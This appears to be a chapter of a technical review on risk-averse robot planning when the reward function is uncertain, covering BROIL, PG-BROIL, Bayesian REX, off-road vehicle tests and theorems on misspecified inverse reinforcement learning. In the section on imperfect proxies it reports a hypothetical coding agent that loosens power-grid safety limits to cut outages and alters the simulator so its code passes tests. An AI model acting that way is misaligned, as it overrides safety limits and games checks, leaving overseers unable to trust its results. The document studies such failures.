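To see how the weights work, suppose Rob's current policy takes each of his two routes on half of its runs, and α = 0.95. The policy is then worth −5.5 under each of the nine favourable candidates and −16 under the tenth. Setting σ to −16 gives −16, which is higher than the −26.5 from setting it to −5.5, so σ is −16 and only the tenth candidate is in the tail. The short route has an advantage of 2.5 under each of the nine and −8 under the tenth. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.45, so the program makes the short route more likely. At λ = 0.5, the nine candidates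 have a total weight of 0.45 and the tenth has a weight of 1.05. The combined advantage is then −7.3, so the program makes the short route less likely.

Those weights add up to 1.5, but the weights in a blend of two averages should add up to 1. The excess arises because the formula divides the whole probability of the candidate at the threshold by 1 − α, here 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, whereas CVaR counts only the part of that probability that falls in the tail. With the correct weight, the combined advantage would be −3.3, which has the same sign. But if the program follows the printed formula, the agent is more cautious than its λ suggests whenever the worst candidate's probability exceeds 1 − α.

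### Experiments with a known prior

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over rewards directly, so that they could test the planner without also testing the inference.

In CartPole, a standard benchmark, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced. Javed and colleagues changed the reward to b times the cart's position, with positions left of centre counting as negative, and used seven candidate values of b from −1 to 0.2. The average b is −0.4, so a cart one unit left of centre earns 0.4 per step on average, but it loses 0.2 per step if b is 0.2. At the centre it earns nothing, whatever the value of b. A risk-neutral agent should therefore go left, and a cautious one should stay at the centre.

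As expected, the agent gave up average reward for a better CVaR as λ fell. Under the blended objective, the switch would come at λ = 1/3, where 0.4λ − 0.2(1 − λ) is zero. With the extra weight in the printed gradient, it would come at about 0.59, so the λ values on the published curve may not be quite the weights they appear to be.

In the pointmass task, the agent pushes a dot across a plane to a goal, with a grey region on the way. Javed and colleagues compare the region to grass that may hide mud or holes. Each step lowers the reward by the squared distance to the goal, and a step in the grey region also changes the reward by b.

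| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean of b is +5, but the published formula subtracts b. That would make the region slightly unattractive on average and turn a b of −500 into a bonus of 500. Javed and colleagues describe the region as favourable on average with a small chance of being very bad, and their results fit that description, so b must be a bonus and the minus sign must apply only to the distance.

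With high λ the dot cut straight through the grey region, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided it, and with low λ it took a longer path that avoided it almost entirely. Lowering λ slightly from 1 seems to be enough to make the dot cautious, since a grey step is worth 5λ − 500(1 − λ) in the blended objective, which is negative for any λ below 0.99. At λ = 0.45 a grey step is worth about −273, but the dot could still gain by clipping the region because it is also penalized for its distance from the goal. At 20 units away, that penalty is 400 per step.

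The third task is Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that moves its tip to a target on a table. As with Rob's terrain, the agent is uncertain about the reward function. It assigns an 80 per cent chance to a bonus of 2 for each step in a red circle on the table, a 10 per cent chance to a penalty of 2, and a 10 per cent chance to no effect. The mean is +1.4 per step, but the arm entered the circle in fewer episodes as λ fell.

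α had very little effect in these tasks. As in BROIL's linear program, CVaR equals the plain minimum whenever the worst candidate's probability p is at least 1 − α, and this was true in all three tasks. In CartPole, p is 1/7 and 1 − α is 0.05. In pointmass the values are 0.05 and 0.04, and in Reacher both are 0.1. Any α above 0.86 would have given the same CartPole objective. These experiments therefore tested a blend of the average and the worst case, and did not test how CVaR behaves when it averages over several bad candidates.

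In an appendix, Javed and colleagues report that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower, but they do not say in which task. This would be surprising for the pointmass prior, because the worst fifth of the distribution still averages −135 per grey step. It is easier to understand in Reacher, where the worst 30 per cent of candidates average exactly zero inside the circle, and any α below 0.7 makes the circle attractive even to an agent that considers only CVaR.

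**Instability near λ = 0.** The most cautious pointmass policy, trained at λ = 0, did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both average value and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the jump in the gradient when a candidate enters or leaves the tail, so they tried a smooth alternative, the entropic risk measure, which gives every candidate some weight and those with low values exponentially more. Its results were similar, which counts against their explanation. The cause may instead be noise. At λ = 0 the whole update depends on one candidate, and in pointmass a single stray step into the grey region lowers the return by 500 under that candidate, which obscures most of the run's information about reaching the goal.

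At λ = 0 and 0.2, the dot went through the edge of the grey region with the smooth measure but stayed out of the region with CVaR.

### Candidates from ranked demonstrations

Without a made-up prior, the candidate reward functions have to come from evidence. PG-BROIL takes them from Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* for tasks too large for ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The evidence is a set of recorded runs, which can be poor, and a person's judgements about which of two runs is better.

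For each judgement that run j is better than run i, the method assumes

P(j preferred to i) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

where R is a run's total reward under a candidate and β represents how reliable the person's judgements are. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. The normalising constant that made inverse reward design expensive has only two terms here, and both come from runs already on file. Testing a new candidate therefore requires no planning at all.

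Suppose a litter-collecting robot picks up three pieces in one run and stays out of a forbidden area. In another run, it picks up one piece and spends two steps in the area. A person prefers the first run. With β = 1, a candidate reward function that gives +1 per piece and ignores the area makes this preference 88 per cent likely. So does a candidate that gives +0.5 per piece and −0.5 per forbidden step, because the runs' total rewards again differ by 2. A candidate with those signs reversed makes it 12 per cent likely. The preference is therefore strong evidence against the reversed candidate but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

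The method is also faster because its rewards are linear. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations, freezes all but the last layer, and uses the frozen part's outputs as features. It then summarizes each recorded run as one list of feature counts, so scoring a candidate takes a few multiplications. In Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, it produced 100,000 candidates from 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours per candidate on a powerful graphics processor.

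On random gridworlds, Bayesian REX did better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning when both received ranked, mediocre demonstrations, but clearly worse when both received more than five optimal ones. In five Atari games, agents trained on the mean of its posterior over reward functions scored higher than the best demonstration they had learned from. Their training did not use the spread of the posterior, though the Bayesian REX paper also used that spread to flag bad policies.

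The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare runs by their total reward. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how people compare uncertain outcomes, such as robot routes through a crowd with a small chance of a collision. People tend to overweight rare bad events. In preliminary experiments with such preferences, a learner that modelled this tendency recovered much better rewards than one that assumed people average over outcomes. A cautious person's judgements could therefore build caution into the posterior, and a risk-averse planner would then add more.

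### TrashBot, Reacher and Boxing

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other ways of learning from the same few demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains an agent to behave so much like the demonstrations that a classifier can't distinguish the two, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that is also designed to avoid unusually bad runs. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) fits the single most likely reward function to the preferences. The version of Bayesian REX they used infers the same posterior as PG-BROIL but plans for the mean reward function.

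TrashBot has the dynamics of the pointmass task without the random noise. The robot should pick up pieces of trash in a white area and keep out of the grey area around it. A new piece appears whenever it picks one up. The reward is linear in three features: being in white, being in grey and picking up trash. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to make the demonstrations and picked the better run in each of three pairs. The copying methods received only the better runs.

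The Reacher test comes closest to presenting an unanticipated hazard. The researchers took six runs from an agent at different stages of training and ranked them by true reward, which gave five preferences between neighbours in the ranking. In these runs the red circle was always far from the target, and the arm never entered the circle. They then trained and tested the policies in settings where the target moved around and the circle sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

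| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in red circle | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

A TrashBot run lasts 100 steps and a Reacher run lasts 200. The TrashBot results are averages over ten training runs, each with a different random seed, and the Reacher results are averages over three, with 100 test runs in each case.

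PG-BROIL collected far more trash than its rivals, probably because their training gave them too little incentive to collect it, rather than because they had learned the wrong goal. Under any candidate reward that gives trash a positive weight and prefers white to grey, the best behaviour is to stay in white and collect as much trash as possible. The mean reward gave white and trash about equal weights, so an agent that spends all 100 steps in white earns 100 units, and eight pieces of trash add only 8. The best policy still collects trash, but the training signal for doing so is weak. Javed and colleagues give a similar diagnosis for PBRL, whose reward emphasised trash but also had a small positive weight on white, and whose policy settled into collecting the white reward.

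Caution seems to have helped by giving the agent a clearer incentive to go for the trash. Many of the 20 candidates had a negative weight on white, so an agent that stayed on white did badly under them. In the one posterior that the researchers examined closely, candidates with lower weights on white also tended to have higher weights on trash, with a correlation of −0.46. The worst candidates for an idle agent were therefore often the ones that rewarded trash the most. This benefit was real, but it depended on a lucky correlation and a limit of 200,000 training steps, so it is weaker evidence that caution protects a robot against a mistaken goal.

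The zero-point problem from Lavaland also occurs here. If every position is either white or grey, adding the same amount to both weights adds a constant to the value of every 100-step run and doesn't change which runs are preferred. Javed and colleagues derive a version of the gradient for baseline regret, which would cancel that constant, but their main account uses value without subtracting a baseline.

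In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trains against an adversary that searches a set of reward functions for the worst one. The adversary can waste updates on potential-based shaping, which changes the reward function without ever changing which policy is best. Removing this redundancy from the set raised worst-case returns in small grid environments and other tasks, though the gain was moderate in some of them.

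For what seems to be the same training budget, an appendix to the PG-BROIL paper reports that PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash and spent 2.0 steps in grey on TrashBot, compared with 8.4 and 0.1 in the main table. The trash figures are fairly close, but the grey figures differ by a factor of 20. In the appendix, GAIL with 82 times as much training spent 0.35 steps in grey, fewer than PG-BROIL, but collected only 3.3 pieces. PG-BROIL's advantage in trash collection therefore looks reliable, but its near-perfect avoidance of grey does not.

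In Reacher, the target had a strongly positive weight under every candidate, but the weight on the circle ranged widely between −1 and +1 because no demonstration had gone near it. The arm trained on the mean reward often entered the circle because the mean weight was positive. If the prior is symmetric, a negative mean was about equally likely, and the same arm would then have stayed out. The average of 20 values drawn uniformly from −1 to +1 is typically about 0.13 above or below zero. PG-BROIL's avoidance of the circle does not depend on the sign of the mean, because a spread of weights this wide always includes negative ones.

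Both agents had the same posterior and differed only in how they planned with it, a comparison missing from the Lavaland experiments. PG-BROIL cut the time in the circle from 13.5 steps to 1.7 and spent at least as much time at the target. GAIL and RAIL also kept out of the circle but rarely reached the target, so a measure that counted only entries into the circle would have ranked them near the top.

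RAIL's poor results show that risk aversion has to address the right uncertainty. RAIL guards against bad runs under one learned reward, which helps little if that reward is wrong. Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern with crash probabilities in 2026, when the cautious rule failed because the planner applied it to a single estimate.

Twenty candidates is a small sample. In TrashBot, α was 0.95, so the tail contains only one candidate and CVaR is again the minimum. In Reacher, α was 0.9, so the tail would contain two candidates if the sample size were the same. A reward function with a posterior probability of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing among 20 independent samples. Javed and colleagues also scale every candidate's weights to a fixed total size, which limits how bad the worst can be, as it did in the grid of red and white cells.

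The last test used the Atari game Boxing, in which the score is the number of hits landed minus the number taken. The agent learned from three preferences between clumsy runs, using three features that recorded whether it hit its opponent, got hit or kept its distance. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean reward and the most likely reward both gave a high weight to landing hits but did not account for the danger of standing close enough to get hit. The blended objective made the agent avoid punches as well.

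Two features of the reporting make PG-BROIL look better. First, the published figures for TrashBot and Boxing use the best λ for each, 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, while the Reacher figure uses λ = 0.15. Finding the best λ requires knowing the true score, which a robot unsure of its reward function does not have. A user who used TrashBot's 0.8 for Boxing might have had a worse result. Second, the Boxing and Reacher results rest on three seeds and vary widely, with standard deviations of 13.5 for the Boxing score and about 60 steps for the time at the target in Reacher.

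### A simulated vehicle and unfamiliar mud

In 2021, Christian Ellis and others at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth and the US Army Research Laboratory tested a different kind of cautious planner in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. They simulated a Warthog, a large wheeled ground robot, in a village with grass, asphalt, mud, buildings, trees and parked vehicles. A person drove it by remote control, almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. They then sent it to waypoints in three places where mud lay on or near its route.

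Each terrain's weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which makes 64 candidates. The method computes a probability for each candidate, so it needs no sampling. It then measures the uncertainty of each terrain's weight by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certain and 1 means all four values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its average weight under the posterior.

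Ellis and colleagues tried two priors. One was uniform, except that it excluded candidate reward functions with the same weight for every terrain. The other, a Dirichlet prior, let the designer build in a preference between terrains. They compared both with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a single reward function. They ran each method five times in each scenario.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
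|---|---|---|---|
| Time in mud, uniform prior | 20.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Time in mud, Dirichlet prior | 6.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Time in mud, maximum entropy | 31.2% | 17.2% | 89.9% |
| Path length, uniform prior | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
| Path length, Dirichlet prior | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |
| Path length, maximum entropy | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |

The Bayesian robots spent less time in mud in every scenario and avoided it completely in two. Staying out of the mud required a path more than 60 per cent longer in the second scenario, while path lengths were similar in the other two. The five runs had the same start and goal and differed only through chance variation in the robot's mapping.

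However, the cautious rule seems to have had no effect. The researchers set the threshold at 0.99. The entropies were 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud under the uniform prior, and 0.759 and 0.797 under the Dirichlet prior. All four are below the threshold, so every terrain received its average weight. The published weights confirm this, because none is −2. Under the uniform prior, they are 1 for asphalt, −0.258 for grass and −0.687 for mud.

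The mud weight is close to what it would be if the robot had learned nothing. With asphalt fixed at 1 and every remaining candidate equally likely, the average mud weight is −0.6 and the entropy is 0.995. That entropy would have triggered the rule, so something in the inference moved the mud weight slightly even though the demonstrations contained no mud. The grass weight is higher, probably because the demonstrator drove on a little grass.

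The experiment compares an average over candidate reward functions with a single estimate. Maximum-entropy learning left mud at its starting weight of zero because nothing in the demonstrations changed it, so it ranked mud above grass, which it weighted at −0.304. The Bayesian average ranked mud below grass. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to high uncertainty about mud, but a risk-neutral planner with the same prior would have behaved the same way. The Dirichlet prior did better in the first scenario because it gave mud a lower weight, −1.253. It is hard to credit that to caution, because the prior reflects what the designer already believes about terrain.

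A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule under the uniform prior, giving both grass and mud a weight of −2. The robot would then have stayed on asphalt where it was available, but would have had no reason to prefer grass to mud when it had to leave the road.

The simulation also supplied perfect labels for every patch of ground, and the robot mapped the area before planning. The experiment did not test whether a camera would have recognised the mud.

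### Real vehicles

PG-BROIL's tests, like those with the Warthog, were all in simulation. The most similar physical tests were in off-road driving, where researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have used CVaR with costs learned from human drivers. A cost is a negative reward, so CVaR here is the average of the highest costs.

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving. Each network learned by inverse reinforcement learning to assign a cost to each map cell from measurements such as height, slope and roughness. The networks' costs tend to differ on terrain that is rare in the data, and the researchers used these differences in place of a posterior. For each cell, the vehicle's computer took the CVaR of the 16 costs. This resembles the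 per-step rule in Lavaland, because a different network can give the worst cost in each cell.

A full-size all-terrain vehicle drove a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh, with a safety driver who took over when it was about to hit something or missed a waypoint. With a baseline that treated tall objects as obstacles, the vehicle needed seven interventions. With the learned costs, it needed three when the planner averaged the networks' costs, four in a cautious setting with CVaR at 0.9, and four in a deliberately reckless setting that averaged the lowest costs.

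Learning the costs clearly helped. Caution did not reduce the number of interventions, but the cautious vehicle went round grass about 25 centimetres high that some of the other versions drove through, and it travelled farther and more slowly. Triest and colleagues leave open how to choose the level of caution, which depends on speed, surroundings and the operator's wishes. They also found that ensembles of linear cost functions gave nearly the same map at every level of CVaR. The sixteen linear models were fitted to the same drives and apparently gave similar costs even for terrain on which the drives gave little information. A posterior over linear weights, as in Bayesian REX, would have kept the uncertainty about that terrain.

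A later system, *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It uses one network, trained on about four hours of driving, to output probabilities for a range of possible costs in each cell. The planner then takes the CVaR of that distribution. It is more cautious when the vehicle is going fast and less cautious when the vehicle is making little progress, so that uncertain terrain such as grass does not leave it stuck.

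On a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, the same network had two collisions without CVaR and none with it. With CVaR, interventions fell from two to one, and average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. Part of the trail had traffic cones on it, and the training data contained no cones. The version without CVaR planned a path through them. The version with CVaR penalised the cones enough that the vehicle left the trail and went round them through the grass.

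A real vehicle avoided cones, a hazard missing from the demonstrations, and the cautious planner was the only difference between the two versions. But the evidence is a handful of events on one course. The distribution also comes from a single network. It was wide for the cones, but nothing in the training ensures that it will be wide for other objects missing from the training data. Triest and colleagues call their way of estimating uncertainty rudimentary and expect that a more principled one might do better with unfamiliar objects.

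*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested a robot arm on a kitchen task, using demonstrations that deliberately left one feature underspecified, such as how far the arm should stay from a cat or a stove. All the learning took place offline on motions from a simulated kitchen, and a physical arm then carried out the highest-ranked motions. The robot used its uncertainty about the reward to choose questions for a person, but the planner did not hedge against that uncertainty.

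## Which hazards can these methods miss?

The vehicle went round the traffic cones because its network happened to give them a wide range of possible costs. A cautious planner can react only to the candidate rewards it has, so it avoids an unanticipated hazard only if three conditions hold. At least one candidate must penalise the hazard heavily enough to change the route. The features must distinguish the hazard from safe things. And the inference must not have ruled out the penalty because of wrong assumptions about how the designer or demonstrator behaves.

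### Penalties missing from the sample or the prior

If some terrain has a 1 per cent posterior probability of carrying a severe penalty, the chance that n independent posterior samples all miss that penalty is 0.99ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance that none has a severe penalty |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion |

PG-BROIL used 20 candidate reward functions and BROIL used 2,000. A planner needs about 3/p samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including a reward function that has probability p.

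A penalty can also be in the sample without changing the chosen route. Suppose that in the two-route example only 1 per cent of candidates give the unfamiliar step −20, and the rest give it +1. At α = 0.95, these severe candidates make up a fifth of the tail, so the short route's CVaR is 0.2 × (−24) + 0.8 × (−3) = −7.2. The long route scores −8, so Rob crosses the unfamiliar terrain. At α = 0.99, the tail consists entirely of severe candidates, and he takes the long route. Choosing α therefore means deciding how improbable a catastrophe of a given size must be before the robot may risk it.

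For terrain that never appeared in training, the prior sets the size of the penalty, and programmers often choose the prior's range for convenience. Suppose each dirt step has a reward of −0.1 and no weight can go below −1. Then a lava cell can never be rated worse than ten dirt steps. A route with four dirt steps and one lava cell scores −1.4 in the worst case, while a detour of fifteen dirt steps scores −1.5, so even a planner that considers only the worst case drives through the lava.

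*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* notes that a designer who wants to allow for water being ten times worse than grass needs more possible weights than the four used for the simulated Warthog, or a set with uneven spacing. A larger set takes a lot of computation for a method that scores every combination, since ten possible weights for each of ten terrains make ten billion candidates.

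### Hazards that the features hide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland had encoded each terrain as a colour, using red, green and blue values, probably no reward function available to Rob would have represented the true reward well. An example with invented colours shows how badly this could go. Its rewards for the three familiar terrains are those the researchers intended in their harder conditions.

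| Terrain | Red | Green | Blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.83 |

The rewards of the three familiar terrains fix all three colour weights, and those weights make lava nearly as good as the target. No choice of weights can therefore penalise lava heavily and still get the other three terrains right. Evidence from behaviour alone would leave the candidate reward functions some room to differ, but with these colours, the reward for lava always equals 1.67 times the gap between dirt and grass plus a third of the reward for the target. Every candidate that ranks dirt above grass and gives the target a positive reward also gives lava a positive reward, so a worst-case planner has no reason to avoid lava.

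A terrain classifier can hide lava more directly if a robot's candidate reward functions use only the classifier's labels. If the classifier labelled a lava cell as the target, every candidate would give that cell the target's reward. Rob was better off in Lavaland's classifier condition because its candidates used the raw numbers for each cell.

The Warthog study avoided this difficulty because its simulator gave mud its own label. The method requires a feature for any terrain whose weight is unknown, and the researchers leave learning features from raw sensor data to later work. The experiment therefore tested a hazard that was missing from the demonstrations but already had a category, which is easier to handle than one that nobody thought of.

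These methods can also miss hazards that arise when familiar features take new values or appear in new combinations. Suppose speed is a feature and a demonstrator drives at 1 to 3 metres per second, seeming to prefer the faster end. All the candidates then give speed a weight close to +1, so they value 10 metres per second at about +10. Or suppose the demonstrations include puddles and electric cables, always in different places, and show that each is a minor nuisance worth about −1. Every candidate will then value a live cable lying in a puddle at about −2. In both cases the candidates agree because they are all linear, and sampling more of them does not change that.

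### When the model of the designer is wrong

The formula for IRD makes a designer's mistakes exponentially less likely as they become more costly. This is reasonable for a designer who knows the costs. Suppose instead that Alice's lawn hides sprinkler heads that can break Rob's wheels, and she doesn't know it. On the grass map from the earlier example, she can write −1 or −3 for grass, and she writes −1, which sends Rob over two grass cells. If she had known about the sprinklers, she would have wanted a weight of −30. Starting from four equally probable candidates, Rob reaches these conclusions:

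| True weight on grass | β = 0.05 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2% | 43.5% | 49.5% |
| −1 | 32.7% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| −3 | 29.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| −30 | 3.6% | 3 in 100 million | practically 0 |

If the true weight were −30, writing −1 would have lost Alice 56 points, and the model assigns almost no probability to a mistake that large. At β = 0.05, a planner with a few hundred samples would include the severe candidate and avoid the grass if it could. At β = 0.3, the worst candidate it is likely to sample is −3. The Warthog experiments used β = 0.3 to express relatively low confidence in the demonstrator, although the effect of β depends on the reward scale.

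Repeating the mistake makes the problem worse, because Rob treats each repetition as independent evidence. If Alice writes −1 for ten similar lawns, the probability Rob assigns to −30 falls to about one in ten billion, even at β = 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model assumes independent mistakes, and they leave systematic bias and tests with human designers to future work.

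Demonstrators can mislead a robot in similar ways. Suppose a driver takes a rough track that saves 1 unit of effort now but does 5 units of damage to the tyres five steps later. The driver is impatient and halves the value of anything for each step it is delayed, so the damage counts for only 0.16. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the damage must be less than 1.7 units, or the driver would have taken another road. A driver may also cross mud because a locked gate blocks the dry road. If the gate isn't on the robot's map, the robot will treat the crossing as a free choice and raise its estimate of the reward for mud.

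In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study mathematically whether a learner with unlimited data will still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly if the demonstrator doesn't behave as the learner assumes. If the learner assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any departure from that assumption can make the ranking wrong. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the sole mistake is the value of β. A wrong β merely rescales the inferred reward, because the demonstrator's behaviour depends on β multiplied by the reward. If only the best policies have to be identified correctly, this learner succeeds with any demonstrator who tries every action sometimes and picks the best ones most often. But none of the standard models is robust to a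 wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

The result about β applies to unlimited data, but Rob has one proxy or a few demonstrations. His caution depends on the spread of the posterior, which β controls, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. On their scale, two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Geometrically, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the reward functions, where 180 degrees is a complete reversal. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct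 discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Two people with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a slight error in the record is enough to mistake one for the other. A posterior would help here, because it would include both possibilities and a cautious planner could hedge between them. It would not help the robot that got the driver's discount factor wrong, because its posterior would concentrate around a wrong answer as data came in.

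These theorems concern the worst cases among all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions, for instance to those that depend on a few features, might remove the bad cases, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward. In the colour example, the true reward was outside the set. In 2021 experiments by Chan and others that used models of human behaviour from psychology, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Skalse and Abate expect that no model of people will ever be free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

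### Learning the person's biases as well

Even if the robot is also uncertain about the demonstrator's biases, it cannot infer both the biases and the reward from observation alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this by splitting a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can fit any behaviour. Alice may avoid grass because she dislikes it and plans well, or because she loves it and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Watching her in more places doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

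Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, which would usually break such a tie, fails here because the reversed pair (opposite reward, opposite planner) is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd pairs are even simpler, such as one that describes a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

A cautious robot can't do better than its reference behaviour either if its candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite. A policy worth v more than the reference point under one is worth v less under the other, so its worst-case value relative to that point is never above zero. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

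They conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it cannot learn by observing them. The formula with β is one such assumption. It rules out a perfectly perverse Alice, and also an Alice who doesn't know about the sprinklers.

### A proof about imperfect proxies

Even if the robot's model of the designer is right and its posterior is exactly what the evidence justifies, a highly capable agent may still cause a catastrophe, according to the proof in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In the paper's model, the designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and conveys limited information about it through a proxy. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and then chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

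A catastrophe is a value below some threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the goal. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's, which the paper expects to be much worse, since most ways of rearranging the world are bad for people. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs a power grid and gets a reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

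The theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

D(V, q) = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

V is the safety threshold, q is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to contain, in effect, a long list of safe outcomes.

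With a threshold of 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. But the paper suggests that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. So how prohibitive the bound is depends on quantities nobody has measured.

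The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, that the true reward depends only on outcomes, and that which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that the designer hates lava reveals nothing about acid. A second theorem relaxes this last assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups. In Lavaland, a handful of weights determines the value of every route Rob could take, so the theorem has little bearing there. It matters more for agents in settings too varied to describe with a short list of features.

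The appendix proves that an agent that maximises the posterior average of the true rewards consistent with the proxy does at least as well as one that takes the proxy literally, but the same bound applies to both. The paper does not analyse worst-case planning, but its argument extends to a planner that scores each outcome by its lowest value under any candidate reward function. These lowest scores form a reward function calculated from the same information before the agent knows its environment, so they are another proxy.

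The theorem covers only agents that choose between policies by their outcomes alone, so a planner that uses a default behaviour as its reference point can fall outside it. Such a planner leaves the default only for a policy that does better under every candidate reward function. When there is little information about the designer's goal, the planner will usually stay with the default and get the value of doing very little, which is harmless.

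This works only if the sample is large enough. If each outcome independently has a 1 per cent chance of being good, only about one candidate reward function in a hundred will rate the default as good and a given alternative as bad. Twenty samples will usually contain no such candidate, and then nothing in the sample favours the default over that alternative. The default also has to be safe, which is true of a robot lying on the floor but not of a car that stops steering on a motorway.

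A default does not make the agent useful, either. The paper's third theorem covers a different restraint, keeping the agent's policy close to an uninformed one. Under mild conditions, some combination of proxy and degree of restraint always lets the agent do better than the uninformed policy, however few bits the proxy contains.

### Does a broad prior make caution the default?

These methods can avoid a hazard the designer did not foresee if it has a feature that never appeared in training. Under a broad prior, the candidate reward functions disagree about anything new, and the cautious planner avoids states where they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as creating "generic incentives to avoid unseen or novel states". This argument applies equally to lava, acid and unexploded bombs, and the raw-observation condition in Lavaland supports it.

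The reply does not cover the sprinklers, the excessive speed or the live cable in the puddle. Although these states are new to the designer, their features are already familiar to the robot, and the evidence has narrowed the weights that matter. A prior that was broad at the start therefore no longer helps.

Also, a broad range of possible weights helps only if the planner uses it. The Warthog's planner used average weights, and it ranked mud below grass only because the demonstrations had not implied a lower weight for grass. If they had implied −1.5, the robot would have preferred the unknown mud, whose average weight was −0.69. A worst-case planner would have given mud the lowest weight allowed, −2, and avoided it.

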